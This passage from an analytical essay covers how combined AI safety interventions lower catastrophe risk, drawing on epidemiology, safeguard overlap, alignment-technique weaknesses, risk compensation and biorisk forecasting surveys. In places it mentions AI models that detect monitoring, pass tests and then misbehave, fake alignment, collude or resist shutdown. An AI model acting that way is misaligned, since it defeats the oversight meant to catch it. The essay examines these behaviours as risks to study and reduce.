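Positive correlation between the routes lowers the total risk, but closing one route then reduces it by less. Carelessness could produce this correlation, because a careless company is more likely both to deploy a misaligned model and to let someone steal it. If so, an intervention that reduces carelessness may lower the total risk more than one that targets either route.

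Analysts should be careful about calling routes exclusive, because one catastrophe might prevent another just by coming first. If an AI takeover prevented a later engineered pandemic, a history of that future would record only the takeover. In the independent case, both routes would lead to catastrophe in 25% of futures. If each came first in half of those futures, each route would cause the recorded catastrophe in 37.5% of all futures. But closing one route would lower the total risk by only 25 percentage points, because in the other 12.5% of futures the second catastrophe would happen instead. The first row of the table applies only if the routes need incompatible conditions, such as a single company leading and many companies being equally advanced.

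An intervention can also make another route more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to advanced AI. This may reduce misuse, but spreading access widely may do more to prevent concentration of power.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% from misuse and 10% from an extreme concentration of power, and the two are independent. The total risk is then 28%. Restrictions that halved the misuse risk and did nothing else would lower the total to 19%. If they also raised the risk from concentration of power to 15%, the total would be 23.5%, and half the benefit would be lost.

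### What removing cancer would do

Demographers have long studied a similar problem with causes of death, because someone who escapes cancer can still die of heart disease. To estimate the effect of eliminating a disease, they build a *cause-deleted life table*. They start with the death rate at each age, subtract the part due to that disease, and recalculate life expectancy and how many people would survive to each age.

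*What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) applies this to the United States. Cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths, but at 1964 death rates, removing it would have added only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to American men's life expectancy.

Keyfitz calls the puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber. One argument is that a cure for cancer would prevent 18% of deaths, and another is that it would prevent none, since everyone dies eventually. The first argument is nearly right in the short run. If a cure prevented 30,000 cancer deaths in one month, only about 24 of those people would die of something else that month. Over the following decades, however, many would reach ages at which heart disease is common.

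The value of a cure therefore depends on how long the people it saves live before something else kills them. Eliminating tuberculosis lengthened lives appreciably because the disease often killed people who would otherwise have lived for decades. The main remaining causes of death kill people at similar ages, so curing one of them adds less. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* finds that a newborn has a 31% chance of dying of heart disease, but that eliminating it would add only about 4 years to life expectancy.

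Gains in life expectancy from removing single causes of death can't simply be added together either. If three independent causes each kill 1% of people a year at every age, average life expectancy is about 33 years. Removing one cause raises it to 50, a gain of 17 years, but removing two raises it to 100, a gain of 67. As with two routes to catastrophe, removing both causes has a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

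The effects of small reductions are much closer to additive, and Keyfitz recommends measuring those instead, because medicine is more likely to prevent 1% of cancer deaths than all of them. A 1% fall in cancer deaths raises men's life expectancy by 0.03%, and a 1% fall in deaths from every cause raises it by about 0.2%, which is the sum of the figures for the individual causes. Similarly, with two independent 50% routes, reducing one from 50% to 49.5% lowers the total risk by 0.25 percentage points, and reducing both lowers it by 0.5025 points. A funder comparing modest grants can therefore often add their effects across routes, even though adding the effects of closing whole routes would be badly wrong.

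Progress against one cause can increase the value of removing another. Canudas-Romo and colleagues (2008) found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though cancer mortality had fallen. This can happen because people who avoid cancer live longer when other diseases kill fewer of them. Similarly, security against theft becomes more valuable as misalignment becomes less likely, provided that theft and misalignment belong to separate routes.

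Like the simple formula for two routes, these calculations assume that the causes are independent. Keyfitz expects people saved from cancer to be more prone to other diseases than average, so he treats the estimated gains as upper limits. He adds that if cancer and heart disease both result from ageing cells, curing one may achieve little, and medicine should target ageing itself. For AI, the equivalent would be a condition that makes several routes more likely, such as a race between companies.

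The analogy is imperfect because humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe altogether, whereas preventing one cause of death can only postpone death. The analogy works best over long periods in which several routes to catastrophe remain open, because closing one route may then mostly delay the catastrophe.

### When the sum is too high and when it is too low

Adding up the effects of individual interventions counts a catastrophic future more than once if that future needs several causes and different interventions can each remove one. The sum leaves out a future if several sets of causes are each enough to produce the catastrophe and no single intervention can disable all of them.

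The earlier example of 100 futures showed only the first pattern. Each preventable catastrophe had one complete set of causes, made up of two of the three components (a misaligned model, weak security and lax rules). We now allow some futures to contain more than one complete set. Each set also needs unknown causes of its own, so a future with all three components may complete only some of the sets.

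| Complete sets in the future | Interventions that prevent the catastrophe alone | Times the sum counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model and lax rules | Alignment, governance | 2 |
| Misaligned model and lax rules; weak security and lax rules | Governance | 1 |
| All three pairs | None | 0 |

Each of these futures counts once toward the joint effect of all three interventions. To predict whether the sum of single effects will be too high or too low, an analyst can count how many interventions would be enough alone to prevent each preventable future. Each future with two such interventions makes the sum too high by one, each with none makes it too low by one, and each with one adds no error.

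Suppose the 16 preventable catastrophes consist of six futures like the first row, four like the second and six like the third. The single effects sum to 12 + 4 + 0 = 16, which happens to equal the joint effect. This match does not show that each intervention prevents its own separate group of catastrophes, because only four futures fit that description. In six, governance is unnecessary if alignment succeeds, and in another six no intervention works without a second.

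If most futures are like the first row, a funder who adds up the interventions' individual effects will overestimate the benefit of funding them all. If most are like the third row, the same funder may reject every intervention because each seems useless alone, even though any two together would work.

### Harms that build up

Some researchers doubt that catastrophe has to follow a definite sequence of stages. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

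Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will be much worse together than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result will be or cause an existential catastrophe. For example, disinformation might weaken a government just when it has to respond to a cyberattack. Bales argues only that this threat model is plausible enough to investigate. Both papers support including such a route in an estimate, but neither gives its probability.

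Bales recognizes that the number of harms depends partly on how someone divides them. Disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday could count as two harms, though this would be neither natural nor useful. The number of stages in a chain has the same problem. An estimate should not change just because someone split one harm or stage into two.

A chain fits such a catastrophe poorly, as a simple threshold example shows. Suppose AI may cause five harms, each independently with a probability of 50%, and civilization collapses if at least three happen. The risk of collapse is then 50%. A chain of three particular harms would give only 0.5³, or 12.5%, because it leaves out the other nine combinations of three. Preventing one harm lowers the risk to 31%, preventing two to 12.5%, and preventing three to zero. The causal model can represent this as ten overlapping sets of three harms, but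 a gradual loss of resilience would need many more sets, because each harm could be mild or severe and could make the others worse.

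## Check how interventions change one another's effect

How much an intervention lowers the total risk often depends on what else is in place. A second safeguard adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first. A safety method may achieve nothing until a rule makes companies use it, and some measures encourage companies to take bigger risks. To detect these patterns between two interventions, an analyst needs to estimate the risk with neither, with each one alone, and with both.

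### Independence depends on the scale

Call these four risks *R*₀₀ (neither), *R*₁₀ (only the first), *R*₀₁ (only the second) and *R*₁₁ (both). Two interventions *interact* if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain two ways to measure this. On the *additive scale*, the measure is the *interaction contrast*:

$$R_{11}-R_{10}-R_{01}+R_{00}$$

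Suppose the risk is 20% with neither intervention, 10% with either one alone, and 5% with both. The contrast is 5 − 10 − 10 + 20, or 5 percentage points. Each intervention alone lowers the risk by 10 points, but together they lower it by 15 instead of 20, so their effects overlap by 5 points. A contrast of zero would mean that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

On the *multiplicative scale*, the measure compares the risk ratio for both interventions with the product of their separate risk ratios:

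$$\frac{R_{11}/R_{00}}{(R_{10}/R_{00})\,(R_{01}/R_{00})}$$

Here the ratio is 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1, so the interventions are independent on this scale, meaning each halves whatever risk the other leaves.

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves the remaining risk | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | +5 points | 1 |
| Each removes a separate 5 points | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0 | 0.89 |
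| The second duplicates the first | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | +10 points | 2 |
| Neither works without the other | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 0.5 |

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. So calling two interventions "independent" means little unless you say which scale you mean.

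The additive scale is the right one for counting catastrophes averted. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with lung cancer data from 1986. The risk for non-smokers was 0.11% without asbestos exposure and 0.67% with it. For smokers, it was 0.95% without exposure and 4.5% with it. Removing asbestos would therefore prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 exposed smokers and only about 6 per 1,000 exposed non-smokers. This favors clearing smokers' homes first, even though asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and only 4.7 among smokers.

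The additive scale also gives the same overlap whether the analyst uses the chance of catastrophe or the chance of survival. In the first row of the table, the chances of survival are 80%, 90%, 90% and 95%, so their contrast is −5 points, the same size as for catastrophe but with the sign reversed. The multiplicative measure changes from 1 for catastrophe to 0.94 for survival, so on that scale the interventions count as independent only when the analyst uses the chance of catastrophe.

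The sign needs care because epidemiologists devised the contrast for harmful factors, where a positive value means that the factors do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For protective measures, a positive value means that they overlap. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) suggests reversing the sign for protective measures, so that a positive result means they reinforce each other.

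Nova and colleagues apply this to statins and blood-pressure drugs, using seven trials with about 27,000 participants. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither treatment, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone, and 2.7% with both. Together the treatments lowered the risk by 1.4 percentage points, 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects, but the data were also compatible with no interaction. In their simulations, 30,000 participants were too few to detect a weak interaction reliably. For AI, an estimate of *R*₁₁ has to come from reasoning about how the interventions work. If they act on different stages of one chain, multiplicative independence is a reasonable first guess, but the analyst should look for reasons it might fail.

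### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

The most common reason is probably *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail because of the same problem. Suppose a company has two safeguards, either of which can stop a dangerous AI system, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time, so adding the second safeguard cuts the risk by 90%.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, which occurs 5% of the time and always defeats both. In the other 95% of cases, each fails independently with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that both fail is

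$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 = 5.3\%$$

The second safeguard lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 5.3%. It cuts the risk by 47%, not 90%, although its own failure rate is the same as before.

| What the company has | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 10% |
| Two independent safeguards | 1% |
| Two safeguards with the shared cause | 5.3% |
| Three safeguards with the shared cause | 5.0% |
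| Two safeguards, after halving the shared cause | 2.8% |
| One safeguard plus an independent one that fails 20% of the time | 2% |
| One safeguard plus an independent one that fails 50% of the time | 5% |

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind barely lowers the risk here, while work on the shared cause nearly halves it. As a second layer, an independent safeguard that fails half the time is slightly more useful than one that fails 10% of the time but shares the first layer's main weakness.

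In AI, the shared cause might be a model's ability to tell when people are watching it. A model with this ability could pass the tests before release and then behave well under monitoring. The four-layer survival model of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allows for shared causes, but only if the person filling it in assumes at each layer that the earlier ones have failed.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

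Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses shared by seven alignment techniques. They start with an example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but they would be no better than one technique if they always failed together.

Three of the techniques adjust a model through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI rates the answers using written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

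The other four differ more from one another:

- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own.
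- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train the combined skill into a stronger system.

Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. The first is that safety requires spending more money or giving up more performance than developers will accept, and the second is that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. The third is that models start pretending to be aligned early in training, and the fourth is that AI systems collude. The fifth is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to misbehave much more widely. The sixth is that judging work is not much easier than doing it. The seventh is that models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways, for example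 by behaving well only in situations that resemble training.

| | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
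| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the technique is vulnerable. The three feedback techniques share five weaknesses, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows. All three rely on the usual way of building models, which is to train a model on vast amounts of data and then adjust its behaviour. They are also cheap, so companies are most likely to combine these techniques. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky.

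Their general advice is to favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the leading ones, often even over techniques that are more reliable individually. The safeguard that fails half the time shows why this can be right. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious. Their more specific suggestions concern three areas of research:

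1. **Scientist AI and iterated amplification** have few weaknesses apart from their cost. Companies in competition are unlikely to pay it, so Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects. They prefer Scientist AI because it does not depend on people labelling data and has no obvious limit on performance.
2. **Debate combined with representation engineering** would cover nearly all the conditions, because each technique resists most of what defeats the other. Researchers would first have to find out whether debate works in practice and whether developers can add it to their normal training.
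3. **Generalization from alignment training** deserves more study because six of the seven techniques depend on it.

These suggestions are only as reliable as the table, which records the judgement of two researchers, Dung and Mai, on a small selection of techniques. They call their analysis exploratory. The entries for iterated amplification are especially doubtful. The table marks it as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai concede in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four.

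Combining techniques also cannot remove the first weakness. If debate is too expensive for companies to use, adding representation engineering does not make it cheaper. A technique with one likely weakness may be worse than one with five unlikely ones, so estimating the joint effect requires estimating how likely each weakness is, not just counting them.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Dung and Mai use the "Swiss cheese model" from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this model for assuming that failures are random. It also criticizes the practice of assuming that each part has a low probability of failure, multiplying those probabilities, and ignoring the risk because the product is tiny. Such calculations often use the manufacturer's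 figures unchecked and leave out poor maintenance.

Organizations can weaken many safeguards at once. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail. According to Kroll and colleagues, NASA had come to treat departures from safe practice as normal. At an AI company, pressure to release a model quickly could similarly shorten testing, weaken the security review and discourage staff from reporting problems. A list of technical weaknesses would not include this common cause.

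Their more fundamental objection is that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. They describe a health-care model that judged how ill patients were by their past medical costs. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk "from AI", and their examples are ordinary industrial and social failures, so their work gives no probability for an AI catastrophe. It does suggest adding a term to the calculation for catastrophes that no safeguard would stop even when working as designed. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 2%, two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of about 3%, not 1%. Adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring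 the risk below 2%.

### Interventions that need each other

Some interventions do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a new alignment method prevents half of the misalignment cases at developers that adopt it, and a law requiring it would raise adoption from 20% of developers to 80%. If cases are spread evenly among developers, the method prevents 10% of them without the law and 40% with it. The law alone prevents none, because there would be no method to require.

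If misalignment carries a 20% risk and there are no other routes, the four risks are:

| | No law | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 20% | 20% |
| Method | 18% | 12% |

The single effects are 2 points for the method and zero for the law, but the joint effect is 8 points. The interaction contrast is −6. A funder who ranked projects by their single effects would reject the law, yet once the method exists the law removes 6 points, three times as much as the method does alone. (How much of the 8 points to credit to each is a separate question, which Shapley shares answer by averaging over the possible orders.)

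The law can also be worth passing before the method exists. If there is a 50% chance that researchers will develop the method in time, the law lowers the expected risk from 19% to 16%. This assumes that legislators can write and pass the law before the method exists, without knowing exactly what the law will require.

Assuming that cases are spread evenly across developers probably makes both figures too high. Suppose the 20% of developers who adopt the method voluntarily would have caused 10% of the cases, while the 20% who ignore the law would cause 40%. The method then averts 5% of cases without the law and 30% with it. Both effects are smaller, but the law now multiplies the method's effect by six instead of four, because the developers it adds are more dangerous on average than the voluntary adopters.

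Dung and Mai's table contains likely examples of such pairs. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few technical weaknesses but cost too much for a company that fears falling behind. Public funding, or a rule binding every competitor, could therefore determine whether research on them has any effect.

### Safety that invites more risk

An intervention can also lose some of its benefit, or do harm, through *risk compensation*, which occurs when people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. For example, the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have made some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

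The post describes a simple model with one company. Outsiders first do an amount *S* of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-C/S}$, so more capability is more dangerous and safety work offsets it. The company values survival at *C* + *k* and catastrophe at zero, where *k* is how much better life without the AI system is than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses *C* to maximize

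$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

The company's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. If *k* is zero, the company matches any increase in safety with an equal increase in capability, so the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If *k* is positive, the more typical case according to the post, extra safety work *lowers* the chance of survival once *S* exceeds *k*.

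Aviation shows how this can happen. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total. But the result has limits. Once people were flying widely, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

The table shows both patterns for *k* = 1. In the last two columns, the company does not raise capability above 3, either because it would gain nothing or because a law forbids it.

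| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 3 | 86% |

Suppose safety work stands at 4. Imposing the legal limit alone changes nothing, since the company would choose 3 anyway. Raising safety work to 10 without the limit reduces survival from 47% to 41%, but doing both raises it to 74%.

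Whether real AI companies behave like this depends on how much they are holding back. A commenter on the post argued that they were not holding back much and perhaps never would. A company that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to better safety by speeding up, so safety work brings its full benefit. The post's author largely agreed about the companies of the time, but expected restraint to become more important as systems became more valuable and more dangerous. They took no firm position on how large the effect would be for AI.

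Competition can make the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies can use a safety breakthrough to build riskier systems and outcompete their rivals, which may cancel the whole benefit. In this model, a small safety improvement may not reduce risk at all, while a large one helps because companies reach a point where extra performance is too expensive. Like the commenter, Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research helps most when companies are *not* safety-conscious. But it considers an overall increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because this happens in the model only under two restrictive assumptions.

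### What happened on the roads

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, largely cancelling the benefit. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on risk compensation in HIV prevention, reports that later research showed his results were wrong.

Seat-belt laws provide a stronger test. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) studied American states from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. In the main analysis, deaths among people outside vehicles did not clearly change. A few alternative analyses found increases, including three of the four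 that gave more weight to populous states and looked at states replacing a weaker law with a stronger one.

Other studies do find riskier behaviour. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) examined records for 2.6 million cars in Israel. Car models with systems that warn of collisions or lane departures had more speeding tickets, but only among drivers prone to breaking traffic rules. The data describe car models, not individual drivers, so part of the pattern may reflect who buys these cars. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. In a laboratory task, those wearing the helmet took more risks, although it could not protect them. Yet *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*,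 a review of earlier reviews, concludes that helmets' protection likely outweighs any change in cyclists' behaviour.

On ordinary roads, then, compensation seems to be partial at most. This is only limited reassurance about AI, because AI companies competing for a lead may be more like racing drivers than commuters. *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of a large effect in NASCAR, the American stock-car races, where driving slightly faster can noticeably improve the chance of winning.

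### Delaying a failure until it is worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures could increase the danger even if nobody becomes more reckless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. The argument about AI has four premises:

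1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss three kinds of reply. *Optimists* deny the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, whereas causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. *Mitigators* want to limit the damage from failures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect mitigation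 to face the same obstacles, but accept that some measures may both prevent and soften a failure, like handles on the cliff that the climber can grab as she falls.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose an early failure would have a 5% chance of ending in existential catastrophe and a later one, with stronger AI, a 20% chance. If only the first failure matters, a safety measure that merely delays it raises the risk from 5% to 20%. But if the measure prevents failure altogether in more than 75% of cases and delays it in the rest, the risk falls below 5%. The measure therefore doesn't have to be perfect to lower the risk, though 75% is still a demanding target.

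*Holists* object that later failures matter too. In an example from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack larger but still saves 2,000 lives. The three reply that the AI case is less clear, because an early disaster might prevent a later one, and safer AI might attract money that brings the final catastrophe closer.

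With the same figures, if development continues after an early failure and the later risk stays at 20%, the total risk without the measure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. By removing the early failure, the measure lowers the total to 20%. The measure would do harm only if the early failure taught or frightened people enough to bring the later risk below about 16%. That could happen, but the climbing example doesn't show that it would.

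In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one commenter objected that the central safety proposal is to pause AI development. A pause would keep AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise does not apply to it. Another commenter worried that the argument applied to their own alignment proposals, but added that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising alignment method. If developers would build the more powerful systems anyway, safety work makes AI more powerful at the first failure only if it delays that failure.

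## Find numbers for what interventions achieve

Few researchers have tried to estimate how much a safety intervention would lower the risk of catastrophe. The published figures come from expert surveys and from models whose inputs are also judgements. Most cover several interventions at once.

### Two safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

The clearest estimates concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants gave one forecast for the world as they expected it to be, and others that assumed particular AI capabilities and safeguards.

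| Assumption | Annual risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard requires AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other is a law in major economies that requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

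Together the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. AI had raised the risk by 0.95 points, so the safeguards remove 89% of the *added* risk if they do nothing about the original 0.3%. That assumption is doubtful, since a terrorist without AI may need to order DNA too. According to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. If screening cut the original risk to 0.2%, AI would account for the other 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4%, and the safeguards would have removed only 79% of the added risk.

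These are the combined effects of several interventions, and very different individual effects could produce them. The table shows three invented examples that all fit the experts' figures.

| How the safeguards work | Risk with either one alone | Risk with both | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.7 points |
| Each cuts the remaining risk by 43% | 0.71% | 0.4% | 1.09 points |
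| Neither works without the other | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0 points |

The middle row is a reasonable first guess, because an attacker needs both know-how and materials. But an unprotected model might help a buyer get past the screening, so screening alone might achieve less than it does in the middle row. A funder choosing between the two safeguards would need experts to estimate the risk with each one alone.

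The 0.85 points also depend on a scenario that may not happen. If there is a 10% chance that AI gives half of non-experts this ability by 2028, the scenario contributes only 0.085 points to the safeguards' expected effect. Screening might add to this by preventing attacks that don't involve AI.

A campaign for a screening law should claim even less, because some companies already screen their orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary screening in the United States, followed by moves under both the Biden and Trump administrations to strengthen it. Any extra screening from the law might not lower risk proportionally either, since IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully.

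### What a laboratory trial did to the forecasts

The survey's participants had to take AI's capabilities as given. Experts who have tried to predict those capabilities have both overestimated and underestimated them.

Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said that this would raise the annual risk to 1.5%, five times the baseline.

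But an AI model that gives good advice on a written test may not help a beginner in the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site tested this with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three basic tasks used in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with forecasts that 77 people made beforehand.

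| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. AI models have also improved a lot since mid-2025.

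The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial with newer models had a different result. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The last figure is close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey, although the two surveys covered different laboratory tasks and defined the outbreak slightly differently.

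How much an AI safeguard lowers the risk depends on how much AI would have helped novices without it. Suppose a perfect safeguard always brings the risk back to 0.3%. It then removes a full percentage point if AI would have enabled half of novices to succeed, 0.4 points if it would have enabled a quarter, and nothing if it would have enabled only 5%. The forecasters expected a success rate of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one, which would make the safeguard's effect fairly small. I would not rely heavily on that prediction, because the same kinds of experts had badly underestimated progress on the written test.

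### Packages of measures across many risks

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues covers far more of the total risk, but in much less detail. It was a Delphi study with three rounds in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The table shows the average probability that each of four risks leads to catastrophe by 2030.

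| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The largest falls in percentage points were in risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high number may have more room to fall. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The relative reductions in the top three rows are so similar that some experts may just have cut their starting number by a little under half.

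Adding up the 24 risks does not give the total risk. Each stayed at 5% or more even with mitigations, so their sum is at least 120%, which is impossible for a probability. The categories overlap by design. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI helping to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics also overlaps with the others, because a race leads developers to release unsafe systems and so contributes to catastrophes that appear in other categories.

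The overlap affects the estimated benefit of the mitigations as well as the total. Here are the same four risks combined in three ways:

| How the four risks relate | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points |
| They are independent | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| They never overlap | 76% | 40% | 36 points |

The experts' answers fit all three rows, so the package could lower the combined risk by anywhere from about 10 to 36 points. Also asking the experts for the chance that *any* of the risks leads to catastrophe would have narrowed this range considerably.

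We also can't tell how much each measure in the package contributes, because the experts may have pictured different packages. They read only that organizations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues avoided a more specific description, such as spending as a percentage of GDP, because it might have anchored the answers to a number that even experts would struggle to interpret. To isolate the effect of licensing, for example, a survey would have to describe the package with and without licensing. Even then, it would measure the effect of adding licensing to the other measures, which may differ from the effect of licensing alone.

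### Different amounts of political will

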